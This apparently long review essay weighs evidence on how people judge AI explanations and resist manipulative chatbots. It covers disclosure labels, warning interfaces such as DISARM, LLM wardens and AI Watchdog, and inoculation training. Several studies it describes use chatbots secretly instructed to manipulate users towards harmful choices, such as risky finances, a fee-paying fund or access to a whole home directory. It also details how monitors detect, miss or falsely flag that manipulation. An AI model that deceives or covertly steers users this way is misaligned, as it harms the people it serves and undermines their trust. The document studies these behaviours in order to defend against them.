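An explanation can be easy to read and still give no sign of whether the answer is right. Zhu and colleagues call the missing quality error verifiability and propose a score for it. A rater first judges the AI's answer without the explanation. The same rater, or a comparable one, then judges it with the explanation. The researchers sort the answers into four groups and average the accuracy of the second judgement across them, giving each group equal weight. The last column shows the result for a rater who accepts everything once she sees an explanation:

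| AI's answer | Judgement without the explanation | Accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 100% |
| Correct | Wrong | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0% |

A person who accepts everything the AI says scores 50%, the same as guessing, even if the AI is right 90% of the time in practice. Rejecting everything also scores 50%, so a general rise in doubt cannot improve the score. Because rare cases count as much as common ones, the score does not predict accuracy in everyday use.

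Most of the ratings came from three small AI models. As a check, 19 human students judged answers to competition maths problems. They were 83.6% accurate without explanations and 80.9% accurate with them. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the explanations did not help much.

Across seven AI systems, the more accurate ones tended to have lower verifiability scores. In one small model, training on people's preferences between answers also made errors harder to spot. When raters had misjudged a wrong answer without an explanation, they judged it correctly with one 71.7% of the time before this training and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such training makes wrong explanations more fluent and convincing. The pattern across systems may also arise because stronger models make their remaining errors on hard questions, where any error is difficult to see.

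The researchers then rewrote the explanations. Numbered steps, simpler language and a more formal style had mixed effects, and all three lowered the scores on one set of maths problems. Adding hedges to the explanations the AI was least sure of usually changed the score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two methods worked better because they added information. For maths, the system compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, the fact-checking pipeline with notes beside doubtful claims raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09. Zhu and colleagues call the second method "oracle-rephrase", but its notes came from an ordinary model that can be wrong, so they are not oracle flags, which experimenters guarantee to be correct. The gains therefore already reflect some of the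 harm done by the model's mistakes.

Numbered steps may have failed, despite the success of step-by-step displays in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, because the raters were AI models rather than people. A clear layout saves a person effort and helps her keep her place, which matters little to a model that processes the whole text at once. Model raters are therefore a poor guide to how useful a display is to people. They may also respond differently to error notes, since people can tire of false flags or take unflagged text as approved. DeVerna and colleagues' 2024 experiment still provides more direct evidence than any of these newer studies of how people respond to a checker that makes mistakes.

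## Warning people during a conversation with an AI

Unlike a written explanation, a chatbot can respond when the judge finds a fault in its reasoning. If she tells the assistant in the vaccine story that freeze-drying can't emit that much carbon monoxide, it can concede the point and switch to another argument. Her objections also give it clues about what she finds convincing. And she has to judge each reply before she knows where the conversation is going.

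In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either read a 200-word message in which a model argued for a political position or discussed the issue with the model for seven turns on average. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, a shift of about 10 points instead of about 7. Part of the difference may come from length, because seven turns can hold more arguments than 200 words.

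It is less clear that pressure builds from turn to turn. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which small manipulative cues built up over repeated exchanges. But in the conversations that *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) analysed, people became less likely to adjust or reverse their position as the discussion went on, and from turn 21 they mostly kept it. Both findings could hold if most persuasion happens in early turns and later turns make people less likely to change back. In that case, a warning given only after strong evidence of manipulation may come too late to prevent much of the persuasion.

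Warnings during a conversation are usually about how the AI is trying to influence the judge, not whether its claims are true. Manipulation and falsehood often go together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a chatbot might flatter someone while recommending the right hotel, or calmly and politely recommend the wrong medicine.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

The simplest warning comes before the conversation starts and needs no detector. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether that is enough to protect people from persuasion. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one side of a policy issue. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated"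 label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its goal.

Attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because it gave people no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. People who saw the instructions said they had argued against the chatbot more in their minds, and they rated it as colder. They did not end the conversation sooner, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

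Halving a chatbot's influence doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement. This chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and the study did not score its claims as true or false. Participants may have resisted its good arguments as much as its bad ones. Disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit.

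### DISARM: one compulsory notice, then optional explanations

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation during a conversation. Their first version had a permanent side panel listing every manipulation tactic used so far. The 12 users they interviewed rarely opened the panel's details and found the amount of information overwhelming, but they did read short tags placed under individual replies. The final version therefore interrupts the user only once.

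After the chatbot's third reply, a notice appears in the middle of the screen. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social) and tags any earlier replies that used a tactic. A short tutorial follows, and from then on the user decides how much to look at:

- A tag under a reply names the kind of pressure.
- Opening the reply highlights the phrase in question, names the tactic (flattery, for example), explains how it may influence the reader, and describes the hidden aim it may serve.
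- A summary shows the share of manipulative replies so far and lists the tactics and hidden aims.

The trial had 488 American participants, who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they picked from a short list. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had secret instructions to steer participants towards something harmful. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Participants sent between seven and ten messages. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how true a related statement was and how confident they were in that rating.

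| | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of belief towards the agent's aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Rise in confidence | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| Trust in the agent's good intentions (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Intention to act on some of its advice (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The difference in belief was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.50) and very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. The warnings therefore protected people's beliefs without making them less confident, though people who had moved towards the agent's aim had also become more confident.

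The trial also gives some evidence that a warning during the conversation works better than one afterwards. At the end, the researchers told everyone about the agent's hidden aim. In the group without DISARM, the average intention to act on the advice then fell from 4.2 to 3.6, but stayed above the 2.8 in the group that had received warnings throughout.

The paper's headline figure, a 78% reduction in belief change, is less reliable than the 12-point difference it is based on. The short list of topics came from the statements each participant had believed least and felt least sure about. Unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same statements again, so both groups' ratings might have risen somewhat even without a manipulative agent. This would not bias the difference between the groups, but it makes the percentage hard to interpret. People who have just read that a chatbot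 is manipulating them may also be reluctant to admit it changed their minds.

Not all the statements were false, either. Many sensible people would accept, for example, that "AI can help with decision making" or that "Paid services can be effective for meeting people". About a quarter of the participants with DISARM discussed one of the three statements about ways that AI can help. Someone who came to agree with one of these had not necessarily been misled. The trial shows that people resisted an agent's influence, but not that they rejected false reasoning.

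### Where DISARM's flags came from

In the DISARM trial, the manipulative agent wrote a plan before each reply that chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the interface displayed that choice. Because the flags came directly from the agent's plan, the trial tested the display but not whether a detector could identify the manipulation.

Outside an experiment, nobody would have access to a manipulative agent's plan, so a program would have to infer the tactics from the conversation. Smith and colleagues piloted such a program. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and compared their labels with each other's and with a language model's. They measured agreement with kappa (κ), which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement between the two people was only .352 to .486. The model's agreement with them was .010 to .106, which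 is close to chance, and the researchers abandoned the model.

A better model might fix the second result, but the first is harder to fix. If two people who designed the study often disagree about which tactic a reply uses, it is unclear which answer from a detector would be correct. The disagreement also weakens the guarantee behind the oracle flags, because the agent's plan records the tactic it intended to use, which a reader might not recognise in the reply. None of the 12 people interviewed rejected a tag outright, but they had all talked to an early, much more obviously manipulative version of the agent.

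Every participant in the main trial met a manipulative agent, so the compulsory notice was always justified. We therefore can't tell from the trial how DISARM might harm someone talking to an honest agent. A real detector would show that person some false tags, and the notice alone might put them off good advice. Participants' distrust may have spilled over to AI assistants in general. Their belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 on a seven-point scale with DISARM and by 0.06 without it. But trust declined by similar amounts in both groups on the other three general questions, so any spillover was limited.

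The researchers also classified all 1,927 messages from the participants with DISARM. In 40% of them, people simply carried on with the conversation. In 28%, they disputed the advice itself, and in 5% they challenged the agent's motives. DISARM gave people a reason to distrust the agent but no facts to check its claims against, and only 21 messages asked for sources or proof. Nobody classified the other group's messages, so it is unknown whether the warnings changed how people replied.

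### A second model that advises the user

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a real detector and measured its drawbacks with honest agents. Their "warden" is a second language model that reads the conversation but has no access to the first model's private reasoning. After each turn, it either sends nothing or sends the user a private note of two or three sentences with a risk level and one recommended action. The warden can't block anything, so the user can ignore the note.

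The 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help:

- In the hiring task, they chose between two candidates. A hostile agent argued for the weaker one.
- In the file task, they set up a website with a coding assistant. A hostile assistant tried to get access to their whole home directory.
- In the board task, they chose between a bold business plan and a safe one. A hostile colleague pushed the bold plan, although the data favoured the safe one.
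- In the investment task, they chose one of three funds. A hostile broker promoted a worse fund that paid him a high fee.

For each participant, two of the four agents were hostile and two were honest, in random order. About half the participants had a warden throughout. The hostile agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the warden on the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The hostile agents got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the tasks, but only 19 points in the hiring task, where it was not statistically significant. Some participants would presumably have made the wrong choice with no agent pushing them, so neither success rate measures manipulation alone.

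The warden may also have helped in ways other than exposing manipulation. In one investment conversation, it told the participant to stick to her calculations because they were the best path to a high return. This advice about the decision itself would be useful whoever she was talking to. Wachowiak and colleagues say they don't know how much of the effect came from the warden's presence, its alerts or its concrete advice. In their simulations with AI models in place of users, full messages worked much better than a fixed risk warning.

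### When honest advice looks like manipulation

With honest agents, participants made the right decision an average of 8.6 percentage points less often if they had a warden, but the effect varied widely between tasks.

The harm was greatest in hiring and investment. When an honest consultant discussed the candidates' strengths and weaknesses, the warden too often flagged this as steering. In one case, it flagged the consultant for raising doubts about a candidate right after the participant had expressed a preference for him. A hostile agent might well do that, but so would any good adviser who thought the participant was making a mistake.

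The published notes from the investment task include an even clearer example. When a hostile broker promoted a fund called Harbor, the warden defended the participant's choice of Anchor, which had the better expected return. When an honest broker recommended Anchor in another conversation, the warden warned that the broker was "consistently emphasizing Anchor". The warden seems to have reacted to both brokers' persistence rather than to which fund was better. It also reinforced some participants' wish to avoid the worst outcome, and treated honest advice about average returns as suspect.

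In the file task, the false alarms did less harm. Participants with a warden were less willing to grant justified access to a folder, but most of them offered narrower access, such as uploading the specific files the assistant needed. They could still build the website, arguably more safely. In the board task, participants with a warden chose the right plan more often even when the agent was honest.

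### How common would hostile agents have to be?

The break-even formula gives the share of hostile conversations at which a warden starts to pay. Here the gain is 35.0 points with hostile agents and the loss is 8.6 points with honest ones:

8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 20%

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the warden improves decisions overall only when at least one conversation in five is hostile. Half of the experiment's conversations were hostile by design, but the share in ordinary use is probably far lower.

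| Hostile conversations | Net change in good decisions per 100 conversations |
|---|---|
| 1% | −8.2 |
| 5% | −6.4 |
| 20% | +0.1 |
| 50% | +13.2 |

The calculation counts a participant's decision as good whenever the hostile agent failed. This slightly favors the warden, because a participant who avoided the broker's fund could still have chosen the other inferior fund.

The result can change a lot if one mistake is worse than the other. When 5% of conversations are hostile, the warden is worth having if giving in to a hostile agent is at least five times as bad as rejecting honest advice. Handing over a whole home directory could easily be that bad, especially when the alternative is to upload only a few files. In the hiring task, choosing the weaker candidate is roughly the same mistake whoever causes it. The gain there was only 19 points and the loss was apparently above the 8.6-point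 average, so the break-even share of hostile conversations would be more than 8.6 / (19 + 8.6), or about 31%.

All these figures are rough because the 8.6-point loss is based on only about 120 conversations with an honest agent in each group. If, for example, 85% of participants made the right decision with an honest agent and no warden, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from about zero to 18 points. The break-even share could then be anywhere from zero to about a third. This calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the gain and the fact that each person contributed two of the conversations, so the true range may be wider.

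The harm from false alarms might also change as people gain experience with the warden. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, which suggests that they took its notes seriously. If hostile agents were rare and most of its warnings false, that trust might fade. False alarms would then do less harm, but people would also be less protected when a hostile agent did appear.

### AI Watchdog

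Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested conversational warnings from a system called AI Watchdog, with and without a compulsory written reply. The system has a cartoon dog beside the chat window and a separate classifier that reads each turn, which in this study was an older open-weight model from Meta. When the classifier flags possible manipulation, the dog barks, names the suspected pattern and asks the user to reconsider the exchange, without telling her what to decide.

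The classifier looks for five patterns. Participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that had instructions to use each pattern once per task:

| Pattern | Example from the trial | Followed the AI's steer (all groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Complimenting the user's instincts before making a suggestion | 77% |
| Posing as human | Claiming to remember the smell of the bread | 73% |
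| Sneaking | Introducing an unrequested topic as if the user had asked about it | 68% |
| Harmful advice | Suggesting that the user include client names in a presentation | 60% |
| Brand bias | Describing one hotel warmly and the other in one plain sentence | 29% |

Warnings that people could dismiss reduced how often they followed the AI's steer by 18 percentage points, although with groups of 30, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 28 points. Judgement improved most clearly in the choice between two real hotels, whose ratings participants could look up. Half of the people without warnings chose the hotel that cost more and had worse reviews, compared with 13% of those with dismissable warnings.

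The other patterns are harder to interpret. When a chatbot flatters someone and then makes a suggestion, the trial counts accepting it as a failure, even if the suggestion is good. A barking dog could reduce the number of failures just by making people decline more suggestions.

The warnings also had no significant effect on people's ability to point out manipulation. Participants could mark any message they found suspicious, but 80% never marked a manipulative one. People with dismissable warnings reported no more awareness of manipulation afterwards. The warnings may have worked by making people hesitate briefly when they chose, without teaching them what to look for.

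Unlike DISARM, AI Watchdog used a detector that made mistakes. Of the 28 turns in the two tasks, ten were meant to be manipulative and 18 neutral. For people who could dismiss the warnings, the detector missed about one manipulative turn and flagged about four neutral ones. Nearly a third of its alerts were apparently false, since human coders found real manipulation in only 2% of a sample of neutral turns. If only one turn in 20 were manipulative, the same error rates would make about five out of six alerts false.

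No participant talked to an agent that was honest throughout. Participants did make choices during neutral turns, which the researchers added to make the manipulation less obvious, but the researchers report compliance only for the manipulative turns. The choices in neutral turns might already show whether the warnings made people reject good suggestions, particularly after a false alert. This matters because if one turn in 20 were manipulative, a loss of one percentage point on each of the other 19 would cancel the 18-point gain.

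### Comparing the three systems

| | DISARM | Warden | AI Watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects manipulation | The agent's own plan supplies the flags | A second model that reads the conversation | A separate classifier that checks each turn |
| What the user sees | One compulsory notice, then optional tags and explanations | A private note with a warning and a recommended action | A barking dog, the suspected pattern and a prompt to reconsider |
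| Participants compared | 488 | 120 | 60 (control and dismissable warnings) |
| Main result | Belief moved 3.3 points instead of 15.3 | Hostile agents succeeded 30.4% of the time instead of 65.4% | People followed 53.7% of steers instead of 71.7% |
| Honest agents | None | Half of the conversations | None, and no results for neutral turns |
| What the trial can show | Whether reliable flags reduce a manipulative agent's influence | The benefit of a real detector and a rough estimate of its cost | Whether an imperfect detector can reduce steering |

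These results don't show which system protects people best, because they measure different outcomes (a change in belief, a final decision and a series of small choices) and involve different agents. DISARM's agent, for example, had instructions to back off when participants resisted, which may have made it easier to defeat.

DISARM's pilot classifier failed while the other two detectors were useful, probably because its task was harder. It was meant to identify which of 17 tactics and five hidden aims lay behind a subtle reply. AI Watchdog's classifier had to look for only five patterns, which the chatbot had been instructed to display quite openly. The warden only had to decide whether something was worth mentioning, and it could use facts in the conversation, such as the funds' expected returns or the folder that the website needed.

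Designers could use those facts to reduce false alarms. A warning that an agent is pushing hard applies to honest advisers as well as hostile ones, and gives the user nothing to check. It is more useful to tell her that a website doesn't need access to the whole home directory, because she can check whether that is true. A warden could perhaps warn the user only when it can name such a fact, though it would then miss a persuader whose claims it could not check. No trial has tested this rule with people.

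Users can't count on the operator of a manipulative chatbot to provide honest flags, so they need a monitor that works from the text alone, as the warden and AI Watchdog do. But that monitor has to read everything they write. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and they recommend running the monitor on the user's own device. They also point out that someone with bad intentions could use the monitor to steer people.

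All three trials kept people talking. DISARM's participants had to send at least seven messages, and the other two trials had tasks of a set length. Outside a trial, a user who learns that a chatbot is manipulating her could end the conversation and look elsewhere. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs might discourage users from leaving by making it seem safe to continue. They suggest that future systems offer a clear way out when manipulation is severe, and that trials let people leave and record when they do.

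## Training judges before they meet the argument

Training can help people even when no warning system is running, such as when they are alone with a manipulative chatbot. Most such training is based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s.

### How inoculation works

McGuire took the idea from vaccines, which contain a weakened virus that prepares the body for the real one. He studied beliefs so widely shared that people had never needed to defend them and had no arguments ready. He warned people that their belief could be attacked, which gave them a reason to prepare. He then showed them a weak version of the attack and gave them practice refuting it.

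In the vaccine story, a trainer could warn the reader that AI systems sometimes draw alarming conclusions from small technical details. The weak example might be the claim that bread must be the leading cause of climate change because bakeries emit carbon dioxide. The reader would work out for herself that a real emission can still be a tiny share of the total. When an AI later tells her about carbon monoxide from freeze-drying, she already knows to ask how much is emitted.

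*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in McGuire's experiments, people who had this treatment were less persuaded by a strong attack than people who had read only supporting arguments or had no treatment. It adds that a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, covering 50 years of research, confirmed the basic effect.

These experiments measured whether people kept a belief. The method doesn't require the belief to be true, so someone who has rehearsed replies to every objection might also keep a mistaken belief after hearing a sound argument against it.

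The warning can also do harm by itself. In an experiment by Clayton and colleagues, a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones (cited in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*).

### Training on claims or on techniques

McGuire's method protects one belief at a time, so the trainer has to know which false claim is coming. Learning to refute a claim about vaccines doesn't help someone refute a claim about polls. Nobody can list most of an AI's errors in advance, but the method could suit errors that an AI makes repeatedly. If a hospital knew that its chatbot often misjudged one drug interaction, it could show staff the faulty reasoning and have them refute it.

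The alternative is to teach people to recognize techniques that many false claims share, such as fake experts and appeals to fear. This training can help them judge claims that nobody has seen before. But a technique is only a clue that a claim is false, because true claims may use it too, and false claims may use none of the techniques taught.

Training formats also differ. Reading a text or watching a short video takes little time or effort. In games such as *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players learn the techniques of online misinformation by using them to win followers. In writing exercises and debates with a chatbot, people produce their own refutations, which should give them better practice but takes more effort.

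### More discerning or more doubtful?

Researchers disagree about whether technique training makes people better judges or just more suspicious. Early studies of the games compared players' average ratings of news items before and after playing, often with little attention to true items. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* notes that one early study showed participants three true tweets but did not report the results for them.

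Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used ROC curves to reanalyse five studies of the games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve players' ability to tell them apart, but made players more likely to call any item false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* applied the same method to new data and also found that playing increased doubt, with little or no change in the ability to tell true items from fake ones.

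Simchon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after analysing data from 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical or more credulous overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes this as a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

The newer analysis covers far more data and uses the kind of method the critics had asked for. Two of its authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, have spent years developing and promoting inoculation, so independent confirmation would be welcome. The abstract also gives no effect size, and with 37,025 people, even a gain too small to matter to any one judge could be clearly detectable.

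Two other results suggest that training can do more than spread doubt:

- *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies. After inoculation, people found misinformation less credible (d = −0.36) and real information more credible (d = 0.20). A general rise in doubt would have lowered both.
- *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that training focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action (a difference of 0.11 standard deviations). It did not make them noticeably more suspicious of true statements on the same side.

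### What could reconcile the results

Both reanalyses may be right about the experiments they cover, because the result of a trial can depend on which items it uses. Take the judges from the earlier invented example, and suppose that training makes them 20 percentage points more likely to reject any item that uses a technique they have studied, whether or not the item is true:

| | Rejects false | Rejects correct | Gap | d′ |
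|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 1.10 |
| Trained; 80% of false items and 20% of correct ones use the technique | 76% | 24% | 52 points | 1.41 |
| Trained; half of each use the technique | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 1.05 |

The trained judges behave in exactly the same way in both trials, but they seem more discerning in the first and only more suspicious in the second. A trial that pits lurid fake headlines against dull true ones will therefore make the training look more effective than one with well-matched items. This fits the finding by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, which applied when the items were comparable.

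What people have to judge also matters. Some of the game studies asked how manipulative an item was, which is close to what the games teach. Deciding whether the item is true is a further step. In the 2024 studies by Pennycook and colleagues, training improved discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt, perhaps because trained people notice the manipulation but don't connect it with the truth of the claim until something reminds them to.

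Differences in the training may also explain some of the disagreement. The 2023 reanalysis covered only two games, while Simchon and colleagues also included videos. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found that games work better with practice and feedback (*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). If the practice includes true items, feedback can show players when they are being too suspicious, which a lesson about manipulation alone does not do.

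The argument about matched items seems the most important of these for judges of AI reasoning. Training judges on a technique should help to the extent that the technique is more common in false arguments than in correct ones.

### Teaching the playbook of misinformation

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, based their training on a survey of real claims instead of choosing the techniques themselves. They collected 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and had GPT-4o label the persuasion tactics in each. Two researchers then condensed the labels into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and emotional appeals each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with appeals to fear and fabricated information.

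These figures describe what misinformation contains, but they don't show how it differs from accurate reporting, which also often cites authorities. Fact-checkers had rated only about 4% of the claims true, and the survey included no ordinary news for comparison.

The researchers then randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups. One group got no briefing, and another got an accuracy prompt. A third read about the 13 groups of persuasion strategies, including how common each is and which tend to appear together, and practised spotting them in three claims, with feedback. A fourth got only a reminder that using a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false. The last group got the full briefing, which combined the strategies with the reminder.

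Everyone then rated how believable 20 short claims were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven were true, and the other 13 were false and written by GPT-4o. All were about recent events, such as the Paris Olympics or the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore.

| Briefing | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 0.76 |
| Reminder only | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 | 0.76 |
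| Accuracy prompt | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| Strategies | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 | 0.79 |
| Strategies and reminder | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 | 0.80 |

The full briefing widened the gap between true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .39 after correction for multiple tests). The rise in AUC was barely significant (p = .047) after the researchers excluded three people who entered through a leaked link, and not significant with them included (p = .20).

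The full briefing showed more promise for claims on topics that participants said they had known little about, where it widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) from a starting point of 1.66. For familiar topics, it widened the gap by only 0.04 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who lack the facts rely more on how a claim is presented, so a lesson about presentation helps them more.

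That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A planned test found that the effect of the briefings depended on familiarity (p = .0004), but it covered all five briefings at once, so it does not show that the full briefing in particular helped more with unfamiliar topics. The confidence intervals for the full briefing's gains on familiar and unfamiliar topics overlap widely. Participants also rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced their ratings, although the average ratings were similar in all five groups.

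### Did the playbook make people cynical?

Average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so the whole gain came from lower belief in false ones, as it should with a good defence. The trial is good evidence against a large rise in cynicism. But the confidence interval for the full briefing's effect on true claims runs from −0.22 to +0.22 points, so the trial can't exclude a loss about as large as the 0.23-point drop in belief in false claims.

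The choice of claims also favoured the training. About four-fifths of the false claims came from prompts that gave GPT-4o a list of persuasion strategies, and most of those prompts drew on the playbook. The true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and many were plain statements of fact, such as the FBI's estimate that violent crime fell by 4.5% in 2024. A persuasion strategy was therefore probably a good clue that a claim was false, as in the more favourable of the two invented trials. True claims with emotional or alarming wording would have been a much harder test of whether the training works and whether it risks making people cynical.

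The reminder is meant to reduce that risk, and it makes a similar point to the rule that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Guo and colleagues had first tried the briefings on two older language models, which rated the claims while role-playing various American adults. When the false claims were ones the models said they had no facts about, the strategies alone made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a worse judge. Its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false ones stayed at 4.38. With the reminder added, its ratings of true claims rose to 5.40 and its ratings of false ones fell to 3.44.

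People who learned the strategies without the reminder believed true claims as much as anyone else, and adding the reminder widened their gap by only 0.12 points, which was not significant. The reminder is still worth including because it takes a few seconds to read and addresses an obvious way the training could go wrong.

The experiment also suggests that models can't be relied on to predict how training will affect people. For GPT-4o-mini, the other model, the full briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points, more than five times the gain for people.

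### People who left before the end

85% of the people assigned to one of the two strategy briefings finished the study, compared with 92% of the others. Most of those who dropped out left on the briefing pages. The people who stayed may have been more patient or careful than average, so they might have judged the claims better even without training.

Guo and colleagues estimated how much unequal dropout could have affected the result. They assumed that ten of the 155 people who finished without a briefing would have dropped out if given the full one. They then recalculated the training's gain without the ten people in that group who had the best discernment, and again without the ten who had the worst. The gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.43 points. Unequal dropout alone therefore can't turn the gain into a loss, but allowing for chance widens the range to between −0.28 and 0.76 points.

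People who got the full briefing took a median of 33 minutes to finish the whole study, compared with 26 minutes for people with no briefing, so some of the gain may come from extra time and effort rather than from the lesson itself. An equally long briefing on an unrelated subject would test this.

Websites, unlike employers, usually can't require people to finish a course, and those who leave halfway may get little protection against false arguments. Trials that count only people who finish will therefore overstate how much a voluntary course helps everyone who starts it.

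### Debating a chatbot

Szabó and colleagues returned to McGuire's approach of protecting one belief at a time and used a chatbot as the practice opponent. Each of the 61 participants in their analysis took four lessons, each about a true belief on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene or protecting nature. Each lesson used a different method:

- In the reading lesson, they read an essay in support of the belief.
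- In the writing lesson, they researched four misconceptions and wrote a refutation of each, without using AI.
- In the chatbot lesson, they debated an AI that first took the opposing side, then pressed them to find evidence and explain why it was wrong.
- In the control lesson, they received no training.

Every lesson ended with a persuasive five-paragraph essay against the true belief, which cited real-looking sources for incorrect claims. Participants rated their certainty on a 15-point scale before the training, after it, and again after the attack. The average changes were:

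| | During training | After the attack | Whole lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.00 | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | +0.29 | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −0.34 | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Chatbot | +0.24 | −0.50 | −1.35 |

The middle column shows that people lost much less certainty after debating the chatbot than with no training, a significant difference (p = .001). The chatbot's advantage over reading and writing was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much certainty each person had lost in the control lesson.

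Everyone took every lesson, so the first two changes should sum to the third. But for the chatbot they sum to −0.26, while the reported change for the whole lesson is −1.35. This is probably because the researchers removed outliers, apparently separately for each measure. Removing them could distort the results a lot, because they may include the people who lost the most certainty after the attack, for whom the training had failed. Reading has the smallest loss over the whole lesson.

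Szabó and colleagues also ran a statistical model that accounted for differences between people and topics. In this model, none of the three methods did significantly better than no training, and reading had the largest estimated benefit (0.45 points, compared with 0.32 for the chatbot). Debating a chatbot seems feasible but has not yet proved better than reading an essay, although the paper presents the trial as validating the method.

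The trial also measured only resistance to false arguments, so someone who refused to change her mind about anything would have scored perfectly. A fairer trial would include some false beliefs and sound arguments against them, to test whether people who have practised against a chatbot still change their minds when they should.

### Playing the part of a language model

A different kind of training teaches people about the source instead of its arguments. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which the user plays a language model in training. The user first predicts the next word of a text, then answers questions by imitating examples of good answers, and finally chooses between two acceptable answers, earning a reward for picking the one that people would prefer.

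This could help a judge understand why a model's answers are fluent whether or not they are right, and why they may match what people want to hear. LLMimic also includes some inoculation. Users see manipulative examples, write persuasive messages about losing weight, and learn how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

The trial had 274 American participants. About half used LLMimic, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels and labeled some of them "Featured". Participants knew they would not lose real money.

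Across the three situations, the odds that the chatbot would succeed were 42% lower after LLMimic (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). For example, if a third of untrained people gave in, about 22% of trained people would. The confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so in this example the share of trained people who gave in could be as low as about 15% or almost the same as for untrained people.

This result can't show that people became better judges, because every refusal counts as a success for the training. People benefit from refusing to pay a scammer, but not from turning down a charity they would have been glad to support or a hotel that suits them. The chatbots' success rates fell in all three situations, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

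They also found some signs of discernment. Trained participants rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than untrained ones did. Among people who agreed to pay, trained participants promised more to the charity (an average of $71.81, compared with $62.54) and less to the scammer ($43.18, compared with $60.82). But the payments were imaginary, and the averages include only those who agreed to pay, a minority in some groups and a majority in others, so they are weak evidence of how the training affected people in general.

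It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted persuasion. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. Perhaps the examples of manipulation mattered more than the lesson on how models work. A version of LLMimic without those examples could test this.

### From headlines to technical arguments

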